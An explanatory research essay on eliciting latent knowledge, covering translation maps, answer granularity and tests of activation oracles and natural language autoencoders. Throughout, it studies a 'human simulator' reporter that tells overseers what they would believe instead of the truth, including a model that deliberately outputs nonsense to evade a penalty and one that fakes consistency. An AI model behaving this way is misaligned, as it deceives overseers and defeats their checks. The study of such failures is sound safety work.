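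In another case, people ask an AI to make a strawberry from scratch. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a reporter to settle whether the result is a strawberry, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as one. They would instead ask why the object has a strawberry's properties. If it grew on a strawberry plant, people already understand the explanation. But the AI could have made the plant too, so they would ask where the plant came from, and keep going back until they reached a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. If the AI assembled the fruit directly, the reporter can answer the first question by saying that something happened which it can't explain in human terms. People can then learn that the fruit didn't grow in the ordinary way without having to define "strawberry".

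Miasma is a harder case because the human theory is false. Suppose people think miasma, or bad air, causes influenza, while the AI has a model of viruses. Christiano and colleagues would never accept a question about miasma as a convincing failure of an ELK method, because the human idea isn't rich enough to support unambiguous statements. They would still prefer the reporter to say that miasma was present if ten people fell ill at a party and miasma was the only explanation people had for illnesses that cluster like this. They would not want that answer if a terrorist had obtained the guest list and poisoned everybody on it.

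Their preference relies on a map in which "miasma" means whatever normally causes such clusters. In a stricter map, it might mean a vapour from rotting matter, and there was no such vapour at the party. The poisoning isn't miasma on either map, so the reporter can deny it outright. For the ordinary outbreak, the right answer may depend on what the host plans to do. "Yes" is good enough if the host is deciding whether to keep the guests apart, but a host about to pay to have a rubbish heap cleared needs to know that no vapour was involved.

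### Is it enough to answer the clear questions?

Narrow elicitation covers only questions whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening, so it excludes borderline cases. Christiano and colleagues say a training method has failed only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. They would consider a method very promising if its only apparent failures were debatable.

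They also think that narrow elicitation may be enough for safety. If the future is going well, people will be alive and healthy in the ordinary sense, and if it becomes unclear whether they are, something has already gone wrong. People could therefore treat "indeterminate" as "no" and reject any plan unless "everyone is safe" holds on every admissible map. They would never have to resolve a borderline case, but they would reject some good plans. For example, they would reject a treatment that gradually replaces damaged brain tissue with a device if the patient survives on some maps but not on others.

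Judging the distant future is a harder case for relying on clear questions, because people today may lack the concepts they would need. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people could delegate the judgement. Each person would look only at what happens to them over the next 24 hours and choose which possible future version of themselves they would most trust to decide. That version would choose another, and so on, until a version that had learned much more could judge the long-term results. Each choice would rely on ordinary facts, such as whether the person had eaten.

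But a series of clear steps can lead to an unclear result, as with the chair. A person may be sure that tomorrow's version of themselves can speak for them, and each later version may be just as sure about the next. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the person deciding might have values that the first one would reject. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could add up and send the process off course, but they reply that people take the same risk without AI, because everyone's choices affect who they will be tomorrow.

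None of this helps when there is no admissible map. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be then, and suggest that such mismatches could make it difficult even to define ELK. Their claim that honesty, unlike truthfulness, is always attainable also assumes shared variables. If a model that represents only whole populations assigns no probabilities to a particular voter's beliefs, no belief is most probable, and their definition doesn't identify an honest answer.

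The natural reply is "Nothing in the model corresponds to that." But in Friedl and colleagues' formal version of ELK, an answer gives the value of a variable, so designers would have to add this reply as an extra option. They would also have to stop the reporter from hiding that nothing corresponds. Christiano and colleagues note that such a model should still predict what individuals say well. A reporter could use those predictions to give a fluent account of the voter's beliefs, which would make it a human simulator.

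### Can a map make any answer true?

There may also be far too many translation maps. Suppose designers label n yes/no questions about past footage and require only that a map reproduce the labels. If the predictor was in a different internal state each time, some function from states to answers will reproduce any pattern of labels, even a random one. The labels also don't limit the function's answers for other states. For 10 unlabelled states, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to extend the function. If a robber has the diamond in one of those states, 512 of the extensions still answer "in the vault" for that state.

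Requiring the answers to be logically consistent doesn't remove this freedom. First-order logic is the standard formal language for objects and their properties. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that for any consistent set of first-order sentences, there is some way to assign objects to the names and properties to the predicates that makes all the sentences true. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given predictor has enough parts to serve as the objects, but a large one has a great many. A reporter could therefore work out what a person would conclude from the footage, then search for an interpretation of the predictor that makes this conclusion true. Such a reporter would meet the consistency requirement but be no more useful than the human simulator.

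Hilary Putnam used related results in logic to argue that the truth of our sentences doesn't determine what our words refer to. One of his methods is to shuffle the references. Suppose "diamond" refers to the predictor's representation of an egg instead of its representation of the diamond, and designers adjust every other word, including "in the vault", to compensate. If the shuffle is the same in every history, each sentence keeps its truth value, so the reporter's answers don't change and the owner still gets a warning when the diamond is gone. Shuffling does harm only if the reporter can choose a new interpretation for each question or situation, because it can then choose one that makes the reassuring answer true. An admissible map therefore has to stay fixed while the situation changes.

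The reporter could still have invented a fixed map. Christiano and colleagues worry that when a human concept is a very complicated function of a model's internals, the reporter can more or less make up the structure that evaluators are looking for. One of their proposals is to penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor's internals, so it should produce gibberish if somebody rearranges the predictor's nodes, while a human simulator needs only the video and would still work. But they also found that a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it has the expected predictor and deliberately giving nonsensical answers if it doesn't.

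### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known argument that a translation may have no right answer. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" and "stage in the life of a rabbit" fit the observations just as well, because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and one of its stages. Pointing at the rabbit doesn't help, for the same reason. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the word for "same", which might mean "belongs to the same animal as". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

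Quine's alternatives to "rabbit" differ in scale, since undetached parts divide a rabbit more finely in space and stages divide it more finely in time. This makes his argument the best case that honest translation is ill-defined. It may also apply to designers who can see everything inside the predictor, because he thought that even all the physical facts would not settle how to translate.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful. They imagine aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe. We might need a few years to work out how the program's parts correspond to familiar things, but the true correspondence could then be obvious. They are not satisfied with this hope, because they want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any predictor. That is difficult because Quine's "undetached rabbit part" would fit exactly where "rabbit" did.

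For a reporter, though, rival maps matter only if they give different answers, and Quine's mostly don't. The owner asks questions in English, in which there is a rabbit in the vault exactly when there are undetached rabbit parts in it. If the owner asks how many rabbits there are, a map that treats the predictor's basic items as rabbit parts can group the parts that belong to one animal and count them as one rabbit. Such adjustments make Quine's alternatives hard to rule out, but they also make them harmless to the owner, because the answers stay the same. A map that skips the grouping and reports 50 rabbits is wrong, and anyone can check this with one rabbit in a hutch.

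This defence fails when people have no settled way of counting. With the clay lumps, some maps give two objects and others give three, and adjustments elsewhere can't make up for the difference because the owner asked for the number itself. If neither the predictor nor human usage provides a reason to prefer one threshold, Quine's conclusion applies and there is no right number to report.

### What could rule out the bad maps?

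A designer needs a way to reject invented maps without already knowing the right one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a language model counts as a belief. The representation should be coherent, uniform across subjects, used by the model to produce its output, and accurate where we expect the model to be right. It can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The standards are meant for finding a model's representation of truth, which is a narrower task than translating all of its concepts, but similar tests could apply to a translation map.

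Requiring accuracy rules out the most far-fetched maps. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this requirement to the principle of charity, on which an interpreter must start by assuming that a speaker is mostly right, at least about obvious things such as whether it is raining. But many other properties coincide with truth on questions that people can check. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, on statements without negations. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested such probes on negated statements like "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

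The philosopher David Lewis had a different version of charity, which would be risky for ELK. He thought we should also ascribe to a subject the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training. An interpreter who treated the footage as the predictor's evidence, and forgot how different the predictor's training was from a human's, would ascribe to the predictor the human's belief that the diamond is safe. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy for other reasons, including that it is hard to test what a model could reasonably believe.

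Coherence requires a reporter to give the same verdict on "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. This makes it harder for the reporter to reinterpret the predictor for every question. But Herrmann and Levinstein argue that too many other properties are coherent, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence. That is close to how the human simulator interprets every question, so even combining coherence with accuracy on checkable questions doesn't rule the simulator out.

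Testing causal use is a better way to do that. Marks and Tegmark looked for the direction in a language model's activations that represents truth. To test a candidate, they altered the activations along it and checked whether the model got worse at classifying statements as true or false. The SmartVault's designers could similarly alter whatever the map reads as the diamond's hidden location, without changing the footage the owner will see. A direct translator's answer should change, while a human simulator's should stay the same. If the designers then gave the predictor a plan in which a guard opens the case, the predicted footage should show an empty case.

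This kind of test could show that the reporter's "no" depends on the predictor's information about the diamond, but not whether the loading bay is part of the warehouse, because no change to the predictor would reveal what the owner means by "warehouse". It may also be hard to carry out. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, more true beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, so designers may not know what change in behaviour to look for. They also can't assume that one test will cover every subject, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

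Christiano and colleagues propose a related approach, examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers should be consistent because they expose relationships that already exist in the predictor, whereas a human simulator's are consistent because the simulator searches for a story that fits. They probably find this approach the most exciting, but they concede that it is vague and they have no good account of what a "reason" is.

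The owner's interests help with questions that tests on the predictor can't settle. They can determine which map to use for an owner whose insurance policy covers the loading bay, one who plans to sell the half-replaced diamond, or one who has to pack each clay lump in its own box. But they don't help if the owner has no reason to prefer one boundary to another, and they can't provide a counterpart for something the predictor doesn't represent.

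Herrmann and Levinstein's standards also depend on interests, though less obviously. They want a belief-like representation to be useful to the people interpreting the model as well as to play the right part inside it. They also expect that what counts as uniform will change as researchers' tools improve. If so, two teams with different tools might accept different maps for the same predictor, and whether a map is admissible would depend on more than the network. This would be tolerable as long as both teams' maps gave the same answers about thefts.

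### Does the disagreement spread to clear questions?

If the diamond is in a van ten miles away, every admissible map puts it outside the vault. That answer would be doubtful only if some map counted the van as part of the vault and still fitted how people use the word "vault". Honest translation is therefore not ill-defined in general. It is underspecified for many questions and ill-defined for some, but usually neither for the questions Christiano and colleagues set out to answer.

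That "usually" depends on how the situations arise. Border cases may be rare when nobody is trying to produce them, but the SmartVault searches for plans that score well. If a "yes" from the reporter raises a plan's score, the search will favour plans that get a "yes" for any reason. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would leave the diamond in a state on which admissible maps disagree, such as half replaced. A search through a million plans would find about 100 of these, and one of them could easily get the highest score. A reporter that used a single admissible map might approve it. The supervaluation rule would prevent this by requiring all the maps to agree before the reporter answers "yes", so it is useful even for questions that seem clear.

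An owner may also be unable to tell that a question is unclear. Until the nineteenth century, people used the word "jade" for what turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an eighteenth-century owner kept a piece of jadeite in the vault, and the predictor predicted a process that would turn it into nephrite. "Will my jade still be there?" would have seemed as clear as any question about a diamond. The answer is "yes" if the map applies "jade" to both minerals and "no" if it applies the word only to the mineral the owner actually had. Probably nothing in eighteenth-century usage determined which map was correct.

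Narrow elicitation excludes this question because someone who understood the situation would see that it was ambiguous. But the owner doesn't understand it, which is why they need a reporter. They can't tell in advance which of their questions are ambiguous, so the reporter has to detect when admissible maps disagree and explain the difference in words the owner already knows, for example by answering, "Yes, if a stone that looks much the same but is made of something else still counts as your jade."

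## Can a reporter be trained and tested to choose its scale well?

A reporter would have to learn from examples how to warn an eighteenth-century owner about the two meanings of "jade." People can label only the examples they understand, and they label them in familiar terms. If designers stage some thefts and ask people where the diamond is, most will name a room or a vehicle.

Suppose one reporter always names the room or vehicle the diamond is in. A second names it only if a person could work it out from the footage, and otherwise names the building. People could label the staged thefts because the footage makes the answer clear, so both reporters match every label. Then a robber hacks the camera and carries the diamond into the lobby. The first reporter answers "in the lobby" and the second answers "in the building". Both answers are true, but the second reporter has become vaguer because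 the hacked footage misleads the owner.

### What correct feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about a similar problem, in which the two reporters differ in honesty instead of scale. An evaluator forms its best guess from the evidence it has, then gives the system a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the guess and 0 for any other. Training covers only some situations. A system is robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them.

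The proof compares the goal of giving the answer that is most probable on the system's evidence with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer.

1. In every training situation the evaluator's best guess is correct, so the same answers are best for both goals.
2. In some situation outside training, the evaluator's best guess is wrong. There, the answer that earns 1 under the first goal earns 0 under the second, and vice versa.
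3. A system that pursues the second goal everywhere is still robustly capable on the training situations, because of step 1.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable in training, so it may produce this one.
5. In the situation from step 2, this system gives the evaluator's wrong answer instead of its own best guess, which is dishonest.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a system that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. An engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss the subtle faults in some adversarial code. The system could fit the training labels equally well by predicting whether code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say.

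The conclusion is only that training *may* produce the simulator. It depends most on the fourth step, because a strategy that favoured simpler reporters or inspected the system's internals might not be indifferent. The theorem also keeps Friedl and colleagues' assumption of shared variables, and assumes that each question refers unambiguously to one of them.

A companion theorem gives a stronger result when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable truth. Every robustly capable system then simulates the evaluator. A labeller who presses the wrong button 10% of the time doesn't cause this, since the right label is still the most probable one. A labeller whom a certain kind of fake always fools does. (This theorem needs two further assumptions: the system's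 answer affects nothing except its reward, and the best answer depends on the situation.)

Friedl and colleagues don't discuss granularity, so applying their work to it is an inference. The most promising route is through a lemma from their proof. It applies to any two goals that training can't distinguish, if whatever is best for one does very badly on the other in some new situation. The two reporters in the lobby example meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second depends on how bad the designers consider the vague answer. If they count "in the building" as a serious failure, the lemma applies and training may produce the second reporter. Training may still produce that reporter if the vague answer earns most of the credit, but the lemma doesn't cover that case.

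Designers can reduce the ambiguity by labelling each staged theft at several scales and putting the scale in the question, as in "Which room is it in?", but that wouldn't determine how the reporter answers "Where is it?" They could also require the reporter to choose from a fixed list of rooms and vehicles. The second reporter could then no longer name only the building, but the list would have to include the place where the diamond was.

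### When translation costs more than simulation

Even if the labels fit both the direct translator and the human simulator, training might favour one for another reason. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters, hoping that reading off what the predictor already represents would be simpler than reproducing human reasoning. But the direct translator has to translate through every layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and the human's, and each layer can make it more complex. The human simulator stays the same size because it ignores the predictor's concepts.

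Suppose, with invented numbers, that simulating a person takes 10,000 units of complexity and translating across each layer takes 3,000. The penalty then favours the direct translator if there are three layers, which take 9,000 units, but favours the simulator if there are four, which take 12,000.

Coarser answers might make translation easier, but fewer possible answers doesn't always mean a simpler map. If the predictor stores what is at each position, the yes-or-no question "Is it on the pedestal?" needs only six numbers, a minimum and a maximum for each coordinate. "Is it in the country?" needs the whole national border. "Has anyone stolen it?" requires the reporter to get from positions to objects, from objects to people, and from people to ownership and consent.

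A reporter can always get a coarse answer by merging parts of a finer one, so the coarse answer takes at most as much work as the finer one plus the merging rule. It takes much less work only if merging removes the distinctions that were hard to translate. Merging the pedestal with the rest of the country, for instance, saves six numbers but keeps the border. Coarse answers can also reduce the simulator's work, since it has less of the human's reasoning to reproduce, so allowing them doesn't necessarily favour translation.

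A complexity penalty would also affect the choice of scale directly. The simplest answer is "somewhere", which needs no translation. If designers penalise complexity and let the reporter choose its own scale, they need some reward for detail to stop it from always giving that answer.

### Activation oracles

Researchers have built systems that do roughly what a reporter is supposed to do for a language model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of this other model, the target. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation vector from the target to the oracle's own vector, after rescaling the target's vector to the same length. The oracle then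 answers in ordinary text.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about hidden instructions given to the target model, some asked yes/no questions about a text, and the rest asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from. Training took 10 hours of processor time for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the oracles could reveal things that never appeared in the target's text. In the Taboo game, each of 20 targets had learned to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In PersonaQA, the targets had learned six facts about each of 100 invented people, such as their favourite food and country of origin. Given activations from a prompt containing only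 a person's name, oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, up from about 5% without training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

These results show that an oracle can report something the visible text doesn't contain. They are weak evidence of how well it chooses a scale, because each question had one expected answer at one level of detail. A later paper, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), uses the same 20 words and counts any output that contains none of them as wrong, so if the secret is "gold", "a precious metal" scores the same as "a cloud".

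### Vague answers and invented details

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) measured vagueness directly in *current activation oracles are hard to use*. They asked an oracle 77 questions about a model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, and a language-model judge classified 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. In a larger test, the oracle had to explain why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Only about 10% of its answers were both correct and specific, and another model could have given about half of those from the preceding text alone.

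The oracle did better when it could choose from a list. Given four possible reasons for the change of direction, it picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the words at that point. This test had only 15 questions, so the difference could easily be chance. But Torrielli and colleagues found the same advantage on each of four oracles, using 6,000 samples per method for each oracle. Scoring each of 20 supplied candidate words was more accurate than free text, and on one oracle it was more than twice as accurate. They attribute this to generic words such as "secret", which take probability away from the secret word in free text. Some vague answers may therefore come from the way the oracle produces text, even when it has the more specific information.

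*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later account of the same experiments, reports that oracles confidently invent details when pushed to be more specific. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the training by replacing the questions about hidden instructions, which they thought encouraged vagueness, with questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning. The new oracles made more specific claims, but at first more of those claims were false. After further changes, including the use of activations from several layers, both specificity and accuracy improved. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, on a scale where 0 is chance, so the improved oracle was still vague much of the time.

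One of their remedies, which needs no training, is to sample several answers and keep one only when most samples agree. On Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree raised accuracy to 94.3% on the items kept, but only 19.4% of items were kept. For the discarded items, a reporter could fall back on what the samples have in common, as in Yona and colleagues' method. For example, ten samples split between "gold", "silver" and "copper" all agree on "a metal".

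### Descriptions without a question

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The first model's reward increases as the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations decreases. The level of detail therefore depends on what helps the second model rebuild the activation, which may differ from what helps a reader.

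The resulting descriptions often get specific details wrong but the broader theme right. For a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA might falsely claim that the text mentions a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually still fit the theme, and they advise reading the descriptions for themes and repeated information, which in effect leaves the reader to make the answer coarser.

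Reconstruction is a weak check on a description's details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which the true description of an activation always scored better on reconstruction than descriptions of other activations. But when compared with fluent versions that falsified one, two or four of its claims, it scored better only 56 to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. A description can therefore identify its activation and still be wrong about much of what a reader wants to know.

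Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that more training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details, partly because the reward depends only on a single rebuilt activation. Suppose an activation is one number. One description implies that it is equally likely to be 40 or 60, and another implies a bell-shaped spread around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. In both cases, the best single guess is 50 and the expected squared error is 100, so the two descriptions get the same reward although they rule out different possibilities. Chen's alternative rewards a description based on all the activations compatible with it. In tests on three families of models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details. This reward is also closer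 to what a rule for choosing a scale needs, because a description's granularity depends on which possibilities it leaves open.

Rewarding accuracy instead can make descriptions too coarse. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became "vague and hedgy". They got better results by training for 500 rounds without the reward and adding it only for the last 50. This made the claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests.

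Bazzani and Mossing also varied how much text each description covered, by averaging activations over a window of tokens. Every increase in the window beyond a single token made recovery of the Taboo word worse. Wider windows were better for detecting that a model had made something up, until they extended beyond the invented passage. A designer therefore has to choose a scale for what the reporter reads as well as for what it says, and the best choice depends on what the designer is looking for.

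### Three tests of scale

None of this directly tests whether a reporter chooses its scale well. AObench, a set of 11 evaluations for oracles that Bauer and colleagues released, includes one for vagueness but none that compares answers to the same question at two scales. Designers could build such a test in at least three ways.

**Nested questions.** The designers ask for three probabilities: that the diamond is in the van, that it is in the warehouse, and that it is abroad. They separately ask for the probability that it has left the vault, which should equal the sum of the other three. Nobody needs to know where the diamond is, so this test works even on cases that people can't label.

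The designers need reliable probabilities, and they can't get them by asking the oracle how sure it is. Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle's stated confidence was uninformative. In one example, it gave 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. The share of 20 sampled answers that agreed was a much better measure, but 20 samples are too few for this purpose. If the reporter's answers imply a probability of 0.65 for the separate places and 0.50 for "outside the vault", and each figure comes from 20 samples, the gap of 0.15 is about as large as its standard error. With 400 samples each, the standard error falls to about 0.035 and the gap is clearly real.

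Scoring a list of candidates gives probabilities with less computation, but the candidates must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. If the list contains both "on the pedestal" and "in the vault", the method splits probability between them, although both may be true. The scores for any list also add up to 1 automatically, so the designers must score the broad question on a separate list.

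Target models did poorly on nested questions in PersonaQA. The answer to "What is her favourite food?" also answers "Is her favourite food pizza?", but Karvonen and colleagues report that the models answered over 80% of the open questions correctly and did little better than chance on yes/no versions. They suggest that the models had not stored the facts robustly. A bias towards one answer can have a similar effect. Bauer and colleagues found that some oracles answered "No" to almost everything, so they were right half the time on one task. When the researchers compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rather than counting the answers given, a randomly chosen positive case scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one 83% of the time. A reporter can therefore fail a nested test because of how it phrases answers, even if it has the information.

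Designers could adapt PersonaQA to plant facts of known granularity, teaching a target model only the country that some invented people come from and the exact city for others. They would then ask the reporter, "Where is she from?"

| What the target learned | Reporter names a city | Reporter names only the country |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | Invented detail | Right scale |
| City | Right scale, if it is the right city | True but too coarse |

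This is the only one of the three that measures both kinds of error against a known answer. But a target that learned only "Portugal" may still assign Lisbon a higher probability than any other city, and a reporter that reports Lisbon with a suitable probability hasn't invented anything. The designers should therefore check what the target itself can answer before they attribute an error to the reporter.

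Designers can test the reporter with questions that differ only in scale. They keep the activations fixed and ask "Which building is it in?", then "Which room?" The answers should differ in detail but describe the same place. The designers could also keep the question fixed and change the event, to see whether the answer gets vaguer when the news is bad. In both tests, they need to rule out that the reporter takes its level of detail from nearby words. Jakkli and colleagues edited a model's earlier reasoning but left the words at the tested point unchanged. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it had only restated a keyword from just before that point.

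### A reporter that learns to look consistent

If designers can measure inconsistency, they can also train against it. Christiano and colleagues also considered this approach, because a simulator that handles each question separately may contradict itself where a direct translator would not. They gave a counterexample in which the reporter learns to look consistent.

Suppose the diamond is gone but the footage still shows it on the pedestal. A human simulator might give 0.97 to the pedestal and 0.01 to each of three places outside the vault. When asked whether the diamond has left the vault, it gives 0.03, so its answers are consistent. A direct translator that reads the predictor slightly inaccurately might give 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 to the three outside places, which add up to 0.65, but give 0.58 to "outside the vault". A consistency penalty would favour the simulator because of this 0.07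 gap, even though the translator is the one that would warn the owner.

Real people sometimes judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer claim that the story implies, so a simulator that copied them exactly would fail some nested tests. But the penalty can make the simulator consistent without making it honest. It can build a single description of the room from the footage, at the finest scale anyone will ask about, and derive every broader answer by merging finer ones. Such a reporter would also pass the rewording tests. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case as stated, since its evaluator scores one answer at a time, but the same argument seems to apply, because the consistent simulator and the direct translator both do perfectly in training and feedback on their answers can't distinguish them.

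Planted facts are harder to fake because a reporter can't infer them from what a person would see. Bazzani and Mossing built tests on this principle using texts whose writers' age, native language or historical period the target model, Qwen3-8B, could not reliably state. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone. A capable simulator could pass the same test by reading the text better than the target does, so designers would need to plant facts that no reader could infer, such as an arbitrary link between an invented name and a city.
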